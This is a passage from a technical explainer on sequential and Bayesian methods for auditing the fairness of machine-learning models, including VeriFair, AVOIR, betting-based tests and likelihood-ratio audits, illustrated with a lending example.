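With ρ = 314, it is tightest around 12,000 cases. For δ = 0.025, the methods compare as follows:

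| Method | Radius at 1,000 cases | Cases for a radius of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one look only | 0.047 | 9,740 |
| Union bound over every look | 0.097 | 60,200 |
| Zhao and colleagues, as in VeriFair | 0.080 | 29,500 |
| Howard and colleagues, double logarithm | 0.068 | 21,500 |
| Howard and colleagues, tuned with ρ = 314 | 0.067 | 11,950 |

With the tuned sequence, an auditor who can stop at any time needs only 23% more cases than one who examines the data once. The sequence's radius contains a single logarithm of n, so it is wider than the double-logarithm bounds for extremely large samples but narrower at the sample sizes of a realistic audit. The auditor must choose ρ before sampling. A bad choice makes the intervals wider but does not invalidate them.

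Like Hoeffding's inequality, these sequences do not account for how much the outcomes vary. Howard and colleagues also give a sequence that estimates the variance from the data and is narrower when the variance is small. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2021) improves on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds with a sharper concentration inequality by Bentkus.

### How VeriFair reaches a verdict

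VeriFair accepts any fairness rule that compares an arithmetic formula with zero, where the formula consists of group rates and constants. It also accepts several such comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". The lending auditor's rule becomes

0.05 − p_A + p_B ≥ 0

which checks only whether the model favours group A too much. VeriFair then repeats five steps:

1. Draw one random member of each group from the population model and run the lender's model on both.
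2. Add the two decisions to the running counts and update the sample rates.
3. Compute the radius ε(δ, n) for each group rate, using that group's share of the failure probability.
4. Work out the estimate and radius of the whole formula from those of the group rates.
5. Return "fair" if the formula's interval contains no negative numbers, return "unfair" if it contains only negative numbers, and otherwise go back to step 1.

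If the sample rates stay at 0.50 and 0.42, the formula's estimate is −0.03. After 1,000 cases per group its radius is 0.16, so the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.13. This includes zero, so sampling continues. After about 29,500 cases per group the radius falls to 0.03 and VeriFair returns "unfair". In practice the gap between the sample rates varies instead of staying at 0.08. A gap of 0.084 near the end would stop the run at about 22,900 cases per group, and a gap of 0.076 would stop it at about 39,300.

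Whether VeriFair needs fewer cases than a fixed plan depends on the margin. If the lender's gap is 0.15, VeriFair needs about 2,600 cases per group, while an auditor who had planned for a margin of 0.01 would have used 87,600. If the margin really is 0.01, VeriFair needs about 270,000.

Step 4 uses a rule for each arithmetic operation. Let x and y be positive estimates of two quantities X and Y, with radii ε and ε′ and failure probabilities δ and δ′:

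| Formula | Estimate | Radius | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y or X − Y | x + y or x − y | ε + ε′ | δ + δ′ |
| X · Y | xy | xε′ + yε + εε′ | δ + δ′ |
| 1/X, if x > ε | 1/x | ε / (x(x − ε)) | δ |

The failure probabilities add by the union bound, because the result holds whenever both inputs do. For the product, write the error as

xy − XY = x(y − Y) + Y(x − X)

and note that Y is at most y + ε′. For the inverse, the error is (X − x)/(xX), and X is at least x − ε. The condition x > ε ensures that X is not zero. Until it holds, VeriFair has no bound on the inverse and must keep sampling.

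### The error of a ratio

The 80% rule compares p_B/p_A with 0.8, so VeriFair takes the inverse of the sample rate for group A and multiplies it by the sample rate for group B. Write a and b for the two sample rates and ε_A and ε_B for their radii. Combining the rules gives the radius of the ratio:

ε_B/a + ε_A(b + ε_B) / (a(a − ε_A))

When both radii equal ε, this simplifies to

ε(a + b) / (a(a − ε))

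After 1,000 cases per group, VeriFair estimates the lender's ratio as 0.84 ± 0.35. To conclude that the ratio is above 0.8, it needs a radius of 0.04, which takes about 58,900 cases per group. This is twice as many as it needs to show that the same lender breaks the rule on differences. Small rates make the radius larger, since it has roughly the square of a in the denominator. If the lender approved only 3% of group A, VeriFair would give no bound on the ratio until it had about 7,300 cases per group.

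The auditor can reach a verdict with fewer cases by writing the rule without division. As long as p_A is above zero, p_B/p_A ≥ 0.8 means the same as p_B − 0.8 · p_A ≥ 0. The estimate is then 0.02 with a radius of 1.8ε, and the verdict takes about 54,000 cases per group. The ratio version needs more because its interval is symmetric around the estimate. After 1,000 cases, the two group intervals allow ratios from 0.59 to 1.19, but the symmetric interval extends down to 0.49.

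VeriFair divides the failure probability equally among the occurrences of group rates in the formula. The difference and the ratio each contain two occurrences, so with a total of 0.05, each group gets 0.025. The two-sided rule |p_A − p_B| ≤ 0.05 is two inequalities joined by "and", with four occurrences in all, so each share drops to 0.0125 and reaching a radius of 0.015 takes 31,200 cases instead of 29,500. The extra cases are unnecessary because the same two intervals are enough to check both inequalities.

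### What the theorems guarantee

Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair is sound, which concerns its "fair" verdicts, and precise, which concerns its "unfair" verdicts. The proof of both is short. If every group rate lies within its interval when the run stops, the arithmetic rules guarantee that the verdict is correct. A wrong verdict therefore requires at least one interval to miss at the moment of stopping, and the adaptive inequality limits the probability of that to the group's share of δ. Adding the shares gives

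Pr[VeriFair stops with a wrong verdict] ≤ δ

A procedure that never stopped would also satisfy this bound, so VeriFair needs a separate theorem on termination. It stops with probability 1 unless the formula, or a quantity inverted in it, equals zero. Bastani and colleagues could not derive this from the basic form of their adaptive inequality, which assumes that the procedure stops, so they use Hoeffding's inequality at individual sample sizes to show that the estimates converge to the true values. Once the estimate is close enough to a nonzero true value and the radius is small enough, the interval excludes zero.

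If the lender's gap is exactly 0.05, the formula equals zero. VeriFair can then reach a verdict only if its interval for the formula excludes zero or has zero as an endpoint, and the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs would continue forever. More computing power would not help, because the interval's radius and the estimate's random error shrink together.

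A gap is unlikely to equal the tolerance exactly, but one that comes close can take much longer to check. Bastani and colleagues compared how often a neural network recognised sketches of dogs drawn in the United States and elsewhere. The ratio of the two recognition rates was about 0.59. They tried thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65 in steps of 0.01, and VeriFair produced a result for all of them except 0.59, where it had not finished after 96 hours. The threshold of 0.60 took 84 hours.

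An auditor who cannot wait that long can cap the run without losing the guarantee, because the interval is valid whenever sampling ends. For example, the lending auditor might stop once the interval for the gap has a radius of 0.01, after about 270,000 cases per group. If the interval still contains the tolerance, the auditor can report that the lender's gap is within 0.02 of the tolerance.

### Dividing the failure probability unevenly

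VeriFair draws equally many cases from each group, but a stream of real decisions rarely does. Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy (2023), in *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement*, present AVOIR, a system that monitors such a stream and needs no population model. It uses the same adaptive inequality and much the same arithmetic rules as VeriFair, but it does not divide the failure probability equally. After each batch of decisions, it solves an optimisation problem. For a difference between two group rates, this is:

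minimise δ_A + δ_B, subject to ε(δ_A, n_A) + ε(δ_B, n_B) ≤ |ĝ − τ|

AVOIR searches for the smallest total failure probability at which the current data would justify a verdict, and stops if that probability is within the auditor's limit.

In an example from the paper, the auditor has 1,550 observations of one group and 310 of another. The sum of the radii must not exceed 0.2, and the total failure probability must not exceed 0.1. If each group is assigned a failure probability of 0.05, the radii add up to 0.2004, slightly over the limit. Assigning 0.03 to the larger group and 0.07 to the smaller reduces the sum to 0.1996, so AVOIR can stop.

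Maneriker and colleagues say that this gives the larger share of the failure probability to the group with more observations, but in their own numbers the smaller group gets it. The best share for a group with n observations is roughly proportional to 1/√n, because a smaller group has a wider interval, and raising its failure probability narrows that interval more.

AVOIR can always choose to split the failure probability equally, so it never stops later than the same procedure with equal shares. However, it cannot stop much earlier when a formula has only two group rates, because the required number of cases grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks. Even if both of the lender's groups could use the full 0.05 instead of 0.025, a radius of 0.015 would take 27,700 cases instead of 29,500, or 6% fewer. The possible reduction is larger for formulas with more rates, particularly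 if one part has a large margin and can give up most of its share.

Measurements by Maneriker and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared AVOIR with VeriFair's equal split on a model that predicts students' ratings of their professors. The fairness rule set upper and lower limits on the ratio of the share of women who received more than three stars to the share of men who did. AVOIR reached a verdict in 2.5% fewer steps. On census data, it took 870 steps instead of 960, or 9% fewer, to check a rule that set separate limits on the income gap between the sexes and the gap between races.

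The adaptive inequality holds for a failure probability chosen before sampling, but AVOIR chooses how to split it after seeing the data. The published proof of the guarantee does not justify this. Its last step omits some of the ways an interval can miss, which can only lower the probability of a miss, and then treats the lower probability as an upper bound on the original one.

A weaker guarantee still holds. AVOIR never stops with a share above δ for any group, so with two groups a wrong verdict requires at least one of two sequences to fail at level δ, which has probability at most 2δ. The auditor could lower this bound to δ by running AVOIR with a limit of δ/2. But then no group's share could exceed δ/2, which the equal split already provides, so the saving would disappear. A sharper proof might recover part of it. Without one, an auditor who knows roughly how often each group appears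 in the stream can still fix an uneven split in advance and keep the full guarantee.

AVOIR tracks an interval for each part of the formula, so it can also show why a verdict is taking so long. In the census example, the original rule allowed a gap of 0.5 for both sex and race, and the data ran out before AVOIR could decide. The intervals showed that the race gap was within its limit and that the sex gap was delaying the verdict. Maneriker and colleagues then raised the limit on the sex gap to 0.55, which produced the comparison of 870 and 960 steps. In a real audit, raising a limit like this would change the question, so the limits should be fixed before anyone sees the data.

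Rewriting a rule without changing its meaning is safer. Maneriker and colleagues applied AVOIR to COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They compared how often the score rated Black and white defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk. AVOIR reached no decision on the rule that the rate for Black defendants be less than 1.1 times the rate for white defendants. They then inverted the ratio and required the rate for white defendants to be more than 0.9 times the rate for Black defendants, which is almost the same rule. AVOIR found a violation after 3,350 assessments, about half of those available, with a failure probability of 0.1.

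The difference arises because the rule for inverses gives a smaller error when dividing by the higher rate. If the split of δ is fixed in advance, an auditor may try both versions on the same data without lowering the confidence level, because both follow from the same two intervals. *Interactive Fairness Auditing*, a follow-up, adds a graphical interface in which users can choose a fairness rule, watch its intervals develop and revise the rule.

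## Sequential tests by betting and by likelihood ratio

VeriFair and AVOIR put an interval around each group's rate and then combine the intervals. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model breaks the rule can test the difference between the rates directly, by betting. In the test that Chugg and colleagues propose, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the model's decisions before seeing them. If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness.

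### The betting game

Each round has three steps:

1. The bettor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds.
2. The auditor queries the model on one member of each group and records the decisions Y_A and Y_B, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
3. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B).

A positive stake is a bet that the model favours group A. With λ = 0.1, wealth grows by 10% if the model approves only the member of A, shrinks by 10% if it approves only the member of B, and stays the same if it treats both alike. The limits on λ keep wealth from becoming negative.

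The auditor declares the model unfair when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the failure probability, here the largest allowed chance of declaring a fair model unfair. With α = 0.05, a bettor who starts with 1 has to reach 20.

If both groups have the same approval rate, Y_A − Y_B averages zero, so the expected factor is 1 whatever the stake. This holds only if the bettor sets the stake before seeing the decisions. A bettor who saw them first could bet on the right side every time and accumulate wealth even when the model is fair.

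### Ville's inequality

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. In a supermartingale the expected next value is at most the current one. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative satisfies

Pr[it ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the bettor stops betting, by setting λ = 0 permanently, once wealth reaches 1/α. This strategy is permitted, so expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. Wealth is then at least 1/α in every run that has reached the threshold, and it is never negative in any run. If the probability of reaching the threshold within n rounds were greater than α, expected wealth would therefore exceed 1, which contradicts the bound. Since this holds for every n, the probability of ever reaching the threshold is also at most α, with no limit on the number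 of rounds.

Every stopping rule is therefore safe. Wealth can be at least 20 when the auditor stops only if it reached 20 at some point, and Ville's inequality already bounds the probability of that. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, point out that the rule does not have to be specified in advance. The auditor can look at the wealth after each round and decide whether another is worth paying for, without dividing the failure probability among the looks.

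The inequality is nearly tight. With a fixed stake of 0.1, wealth is between 20 and 22 when it first crosses the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm for a model with exactly equal rates is between 4.5% and 5%.

If the money for queries runs out before the test rejects, the auditor can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if wealth is at least U/α. With α = 0.05, a wealth of 8 leads to rejection with probability 0.4. Ramdas and Manole (2023) show in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* that the total chance of a false alarm stays within α. The auditor may do this only once and cannot collect more data afterwards. A lender is also unlikely to accept a verdict that depended on a random draw.

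### Allowing a tolerance

The lending auditor's rule permits a gap of 0.05, so the factor becomes

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − τ)

With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the factor is 1.095 if the model approves only the member of A, 0.995 if it treats both alike, and 0.895 if it approves only the member of B. Five rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Group A | Group B | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.095 | 1.095 |
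| 2 | approved | approved | 0.995 | 1.090 |
| 3 | refused | approved | 0.895 | 0.975 |
| 4 | approved | refused | 1.095 | 1.068 |
| 5 | refused | refused | 0.995 | 1.062 |

The expected factor is 1 + λ(g − τ), which is 1.003 for the lender, whose true gap is 0.08. It is 1 for a model with a gap of exactly 0.05 and below 1 for smaller gaps, so wealth is a supermartingale for every model that the rule permits.

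That last step requires λ to be zero or positive. With a negative stake, the expected factor exceeds 1 whenever the gap is below the tolerance, so the bettor's expected wealth grows even though the model satisfies the rule. Chugg and colleagues allow stakes from −1/(1 − τ) to 1/(1 + τ), which keeps wealth from becoming negative but does not prevent this growth. Their method for choosing stakes, which uses values between −½ and ½, also permits negative ones. In their proof, they state that the expected factor is at most 1 without restricting the sign of λ.

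With this error, the test would almost certainly flag a lender that approves 46% of both groups and so has no gap. The most profitable stake against this lender is about −0.1, and a strategy that learns from the data will move towards that value. At that stake, wealth typically grows by 0.25% per round and passes 20 after about 1,200 rounds. Restricting λ to the range from 0 to 1/(1 + τ) fixes the error. The version without a tolerance does not have this problem, because its expected factor is 1 for stakes of either sign.

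To catch a gap in either direction, the auditor plays a second game with Y_A and Y_B swapped, and rejects if either wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40. Rejecting as soon as the average of the two wealths reaches 20 is slightly better, because this happens no later than when one of them reaches 40. The auditor may do this because, as Ramdas and colleagues note, the average of several such wealths is itself a valid measure of evidence.

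### Choosing the stake

The betting strategy affects how quickly the test rejects, but not its validity. Wealth is multiplied by a factor each round, so its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of that factor. For the lender, this average is 0.00052 per round with λ = 0.1, so wealth takes about (ln 20)/0.00052 ≈ 5,800 pairs of applicants to grow 20-fold. The best fixed stake is about 0.06, which takes about 3,300 pairs. Any fixed stake above roughly 0.12 loses money in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected return. With λ = 0.2, a typical bettor would have less than 2% of the initial wealth left after 1,000 pairs.

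The best stake depends on the unknown gap, so the bettor has to learn it. Chugg and colleagues use a method called the Online Newton Step, which moves the stake towards the side that would have paid in the latest round, in steps that shrink as data accumulate. It starts at zero and, in the version without a tolerance, jumps to ½ after the first pair that the model treats differently. It guarantees a wealth of at least

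(1/V) · exp(S² / (4(V + |S|)))

where S is the sum of the differences Y_A − Y_B so far and V is the sum of their squares. With a tolerance, each difference has τ subtracted from it first. If the lender's sample rates stay at 0.50 and 0.42, this guarantee reaches 20 after about 29,000 pairs, about as many as VeriFair needs. Actual wealth can be much higher than the guarantee. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) keeps the same game and threshold but uses another method to set the stakes.

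The bettor can also avoid choosing a single strategy by using the method of mixtures, described by Ramdas and colleagues, which divides the initial wealth among many strategies and bets each share separately. If the lending auditor spreads the initial wealth evenly over all fixed stakes from 0 to 0.95, total wealth reaches 20 after about 6,700 pairs when the sample rates match the true ones. The tuned confidence sequence in the previous section needed 11,950 pairs, partly because it bounds the two groups separately.

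### Expected stopping times

With a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues bound the expected number of pairs by a constant times

(1/margin²) · log(1/(α · margin²))

Halving the lender's margin from 0.03 to 0.015 multiplies this by about 4.6. The formula is useful for such comparisons but not for planning an audit, because the constants in the proof are very large. For the test of exact equality, where the lender's margin is 0.08, the formula with these constants gives 166,000 pairs, while betting the best fixed stake takes about 470.

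*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021), which Chugg and colleagues adapt, shows that in some cases every valid test that eventually detects all gaps needs on the order of σ² · log(1/α)/gap² pairs, where σ² is the average squared difference between the two outputs. The upper bound is larger only by a logarithmic factor in the gap, so in these cases a better test could reduce the number of pairs by at most about that factor.

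A result by Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, gives an actual number for the lender. They prove that

expected number of pairs ≥ log(1/α) / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data distinguish one distribution from another, between the truth and the closest case that the rule permits. For the lender, the closest permitted rates are about 0.485 and 0.435, and the divergence is 0.00091. No valid test can therefore average fewer than about 3,300 pairs, which is what the bettor with the best stake needs. Agrawal and colleagues also show that when margins shrink while α stays fixed, an additional factor of log log(1/KL) is unavoidable. This is the law of the iterated logarithm again, and it means that the single logarithm in the bound of Chugg and colleagues could at best become a double one.

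### Uneven arrivals and more than two groups

Applicants from the two groups rarely arrive in pairs, so the bettor can wait until each group has at least one new decision and then compare the averages of the new decisions. If group B makes up only 2% of the lender's applicants, each bet compares one member of B with the average of many members of A. Averaging removes most of the random variation on A's side, so the test needs roughly half as many bets as it would if each bet compared one applicant from each group.

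With ten groups and no tolerance, Chugg and colleagues order the groups and play nine games, one between each group and the next. Nine games are enough because all ten rates are equal if every neighbouring pair is. At α = 0.05, the threshold for each game is 9/α, or 180, which takes about 73% more pairs to reach than a threshold of 20. The games can also be slow when neighbouring rates are close. If the rates rise from 0.41 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, each game tests for a gap of only 0.01, although the first and last groups differ by 0.09.

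The shortcut does not work for a rule with a tolerance. Nine neighbouring gaps of 0.04 would each pass, yet the first and last groups would differ by 0.36, so the auditor has to compare all 45 pairs of groups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) considers the related problem of testing many data streams at once.

### Comparison with repeated permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data have a gap at least as large as the real one. The test is exact if it is run only once. Chugg and colleagues ran it after every k observations, in two ways. The first used the full α each time, with no correction for repeated testing. The second used α/2ʲ for the j-th test, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm within α by the union bound.

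They trained models on credit defaults, US census records and synthetic health insurance data, and measured equal opportunity gaps of about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06, respectively. The census figure comes from the appendix; the main text gives 1.1, which is impossible for outputs between 0 and 1. To get a fair version of a model, they added the gap to the predictions for the group with the lower average. On the credit and census data they ran each test 300 times per setting, with α from 0.01 to 0.1.

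The uncorrected permutation test flagged fair models as unfair far more often than α allows. It sometimes detected unfair models sooner than betting, but only with false-positive rates around 0.5. Such rates are expected, because with α = 0.05 and a fresh batch for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% at the fourteenth batch. The corrected version was too conservative and slower than betting. The share of α given to each test shrinks so fast that the tenth test has a failure probability of only 0.00005. Betting stayed within α throughout and was almost always the fastest test at a given false-positive rate. On the insurance data it also beat the corrected permutation test, even when the betting auditor sampled some regions too heavily and had to reweight the payoffs.

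These experiments are good evidence against repeating a fixed-sample test. They provide less evidence about how betting compares with other sequential methods, since Chugg and colleagues deliberately left those out. Halving α with every batch is also a wasteful correction, and shares of α that shrink more slowly would have made a stronger baseline.

### What it takes to certify fairness

Like any alarm that stays silent, a bettor who stays poor certifies nothing. To certify a model, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof and bet against the claim that it breaks the rule. The lender could break it in either direction, so this takes two games with positive stakes:

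1 − λ(Y_A − Y_B − 0.05), against the claim that the gap is 0.05 or more

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B + 0.05), against the claim that the gap is −0.05 or less

The auditor certifies the model once both have reached 20. The auditor does not need to raise the threshold to 40, because at most one of the two claims can be true, and a false certificate requires the bettor to win against a true claim. The auditor can run the test for unfairness on the same data, also at α = 0.05. Any given model can suffer only one of the two errors, a wrong accusation or a wrong certificate, depending on which side of the tolerance it is on.

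For a lender that approves 46% of each group, both games reach 20 after about 1,200 pairs if the sample rates stay equal. A lender with a gap of 0.04 also complies, but its margin is only 0.01, so certifying it takes about 30,000 pairs even with the best stake.

The auditor can get both verdicts from one confidence sequence. For each possible value of the gap, the auditor plays a pair of betting games and discards the value if a bettor wins against it. The auditor then reads the verdict from the remaining values, as VeriFair does with its interval. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on auditing labelled data, uses such pairs of games to build confidence sequences for accuracy measures. It requires non-negative stakes in both games, which is the condition missing from the fairness test.

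### The generalized likelihood-ratio audit

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed their audit to return either verdict. It compares how well two explanations fit the data. The likelihood of a pair of rates is the probability that they would have produced the observed decisions. If the model approved s of the n queried members of a group, a rate of p for that group contributes the factor

p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s)

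and the likelihood L is the product of the two groups' factors.

After each query, the auditor finds the best-fitting rates that break the rule and the best-fitting rates that satisfy it, and computes

Λ = ln( highest L with |p_A − p_B| > τ / highest L with |p_A − p_B| ≤ τ )

A positive Λ favours a violation and a negative one favours compliance. The audit stops with "unfair" when Λ reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and with "fair" when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where β is the nominal chance of missing a violation. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the thresholds are 2.77 and −1.56.

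For the lender's 1,000 applicants per group, the best-fitting rates overall are 0.50 and 0.42, and the best-fitting rates that satisfy the rule are about 0.485 and 0.435. Λ is 0.91, so the audit continues. If the sample rates stay the same, it stops with a verdict of "unfair" after about 3,050 cases per group.

The two thresholds come from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of the 1940s, which compares two fully specified distributions. In Wald's test, the likelihood ratio is a bettor's wealth in a fair game, because if the first distribution is true, each new case multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages 1. Here, however, the auditor refits both sets of rates after seeing the data, which is like placing a bet after the result is known, so Ville's inequality does not apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues present the thresholds as working rules without an exact error guarantee.

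The audit can exceed its nominal error rate within the first few queries. Suppose a lender approves 46% of both groups, and the first five queries cover three people from one group and two from the other. If the model approves all those from one group and refuses all those from the other, Λ is 3.1 and the audit ends with "unfair". This happens with probability 6%, which is already more than the nominal 5% for the entire audit. A "fair" verdict for the same lender is impossible before about 620 cases per group, because Λ cannot fall to −1.56 with smaller samples. The paper's rule requires only one observation from each group before testing begins. A minimum sample size would prevent the earliest errors but would not restore the guarantee.

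In the experiments, the audit wrongly rejected one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. This is twice the nominal rate of 5%, but a test with that true error rate would produce at least two wrong rejections in 20 runs about a quarter of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether the audit exceeds its nominal rate.

The auditor can repair the test by changing the numerator. Instead of refitting the rates to all the data, the auditor predicts each decision from earlier cases only and multiplies the probabilities that these predictions gave to the actual decisions. The denominator remains the best compliant fit to all the data. If the model is compliant, its true rates cannot fit better than the best compliant ones, so the ratio never exceeds the wealth of a bettor in a fair game. This is an example of what Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call an e-process,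 which extends the betting argument to rules that many different pairs of rates satisfy. (Averaging the numerator over a prior would make it similar to a Bayes factor.)

For the lender, the different tests compare as follows, if the sample rates stay at 0.50 and 0.42 and the auditor tests only whether the model favours group A too much:

| Test | Cases per group | False accusations bounded by 5% |
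|---|---|---|
| Betting, best fixed stake (0.06) | 3,300 | yes |
| Betting, fixed stake of 0.1 | 5,800 | yes |
| Betting, wealth spread over all stakes | 6,700 | yes |
| Likelihood ratio, rates predicted from earlier cases | 14,300 | yes |
| Generalized likelihood ratio, threshold 2.77 | 3,050 | no |

The repaired likelihood ratio needs more cases than the spread bets because it requires learning two rates instead of one stake.

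### Results by level of access

Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used census data from California and the older Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups, a tolerance of 0.05 and a limit of 4,000 queries. In some audits the auditor saw only decisions. In others the auditor saw scores between 0 and 1, or logits, which are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to scores. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for the larger network on each dataset, with the typical verdict:

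| Audit | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349, unfair | 2,157, unfair | 708, unfair |
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.172 | 191, unfair | 94, unfair | 77, unfair |
| California, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711, fair | 1,060, fair | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

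On demographic parity, using logits cut the number of queries by more than half, but the extra information in logits may not account for all of the savings. An audit of logits compares average logits, so it needs its own tolerance, and no fixed conversion exists between a gap in logits and a gap in approval rates. A strict tolerance for logits would make violations quick to find and compliance slow to establish. The results are consistent with a strict tolerance, since logits gave the fastest "unfair" verdicts on demographic parity but usually gave no verdict on the two California networks that satisfied equal opportunity.

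The largest saving over a fixed sample was on Adult demographic parity, where the sequential audit of decisions averaged 191 queries and the fixed-sample audit used 4,000. Both were right in all 20 runs. This comparison overstates the saving because the fixed-sample audit always used its full budget, although the margin was 0.12 and the radius of Hoeffding's bound for differences shrinks to that size after about 250 cases per group. Where the margin was smaller, stopping early reduced accuracy. On the California data, the sequential audit correctly found violations of demographic parity in 75% and 70% of runs for the two networks and was inconclusive in the rest, while the fixed-sample audit was right in 100% and 95%.

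The audit did worst on equal opportunity in the Adult data. Both networks violated the rule, with gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, but 80% and 70% of their runs, respectively, were inconclusive. The pool held only 3,362 people with a positive label, fewer than the query limit, so each inconclusive run had queried them all. By then the auditor knew the pool's exact gap and could have reported the violation with certainty. These runs were still inconclusive because the likelihood treats the cases as independent draws from an unlimited population, so Λ does not account for the pool running out.

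## Bayesian estimates of a fairness gap

Sequential tests limit how often an auditing procedure makes mistakes. An auditor may instead want to know the probability that this lender exceeds the tolerance, given the 2,000 decisions already collected. To calculate this, the auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible group rates before seeing any data. The auditor then uses the data to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

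### Updating the belief about one rate

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(u, v) gives a rate p a density proportional to

p^(u − 1) · (1 − p)^(v − 1)

With u = v = 1 the distribution is uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Larger values of u and v concentrate the distribution around u/(u + v).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood, which is p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s) for s approvals among n group members. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the result is another Beta distribution:

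Beta(u, v) becomes Beta(u + s, v + n − s)

The auditor adds the approvals to u and the refusals to v. The posterior mean is (u + s)/(u + v + n), which is the approval rate the sample would have with u more approvals and v more refusals. A uniform prior therefore counts as two extra cases, one approved and one refused. For the lender, it gives Beta(501, 501) for group A, with a mean of 0.500, and Beta(421, 581) for group B, with a mean of 0.420.

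### From two rates to a gap

The difference between two Beta-distributed rates has no simple formula in general, so the auditor simulates it:

1. Draw a rate for group A from Beta(501, 501) and a rate for group B from Beta(421, 581).
2. Subtract the second from the first.
3. Repeat, say, 100,000 times.

The simulation takes no further queries. The simulated gaps average 0.080, and the middle 95% of them lie between about 0.036 and 0.123, which the auditor can report as a 95% credible interval. About 91% of them exceed 0.05, so the auditor can also report a probability of about 0.91 that the lender breaks the rule. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses this procedure with uniform priors for differences in accuracy and error rates.

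The same draws give a posterior for any other measure calculated from the two rates. The auditor computes the measure for every draw, whereas VeriFair needs an error rule for each arithmetic operation. The ratio of B's rate to A's is at least 0.8 in about 84% of draws, so the lender probably passes the 80% rule, even though it probably breaks the auditor's rule on differences.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The four outcomes are approval and refusal, inside and outside the group. With the paper's flat prior, the posterior for the gap is the same as with two uniform Beta priors. The test finds a violation if the 95% credible interval for the gap excludes zero, and it switches to a normal approximation once each outcome has at least 30 cases.

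They also calculated how large a group must be for some result to count as a violation. If the model refuses half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals to count as a violation. If it refuses 90% of all people, the smallest group that can count has 35 members, all of them refused. After n refusals and no approvals, the posterior for the refusal rate is Beta(n + 1, 1), which puts a probability of 0.9^(n + 1) on rates below 0.9. That probability first drops below 0.025 at n = 35.

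Like the basic betting test, the test by Ferrara and colleagues checks whether the gap is exactly zero, although they present it as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds. The lender's interval excludes zero but includes 0.05, so the test finds a violation even though it is uncertain whether the gap violates the auditor's own rule.

### Why the interval is narrower than Hoeffding's

The credible interval has a radius of about 0.043. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.061 for the difference, or 0.094 if the auditor bounds each group separately and adds the radii. The prior accounts for almost none of the credible interval's smaller radius, since it adds only two cases to each group's 1,000.

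Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1, and its bound overstates the probability of large errors. Its radius of 0.061 is about 2.7 standard errors of the lender's gap. With 1,000 cases per group, the posterior is very close to a normal distribution, so a 95% interval needs only 1.96 standard errors on each side. A frequentist using the normal approximation would get practically the same interval as the Bayesian, but would lose Hoeffding's guarantee, which holds for every sample size.

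The difference is larger when approvals are rare, because the posterior also reflects the smaller variance. If the lender approved 30 of 1,000 applicants in a group, the 95% credible interval for the group's approval rate would have a radius of about 0.011, compared with 0.043 for the Hoeffding interval.

Unlike Hoeffding's interval, the 95% credible interval is not guaranteed to contain the true gap in 95% of repeated audits. The actual percentage depends on the prior and on how the auditor decides when to stop sampling.

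### Borrowing information between groups

Combining several protected attributes soon produces very small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) divides the Adult census data by gender, and the smallest group has 9,216 people. Adding nationality reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race as well reduces it to 5. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with 5,000 patients, of whom 620 are women over 80 but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80.

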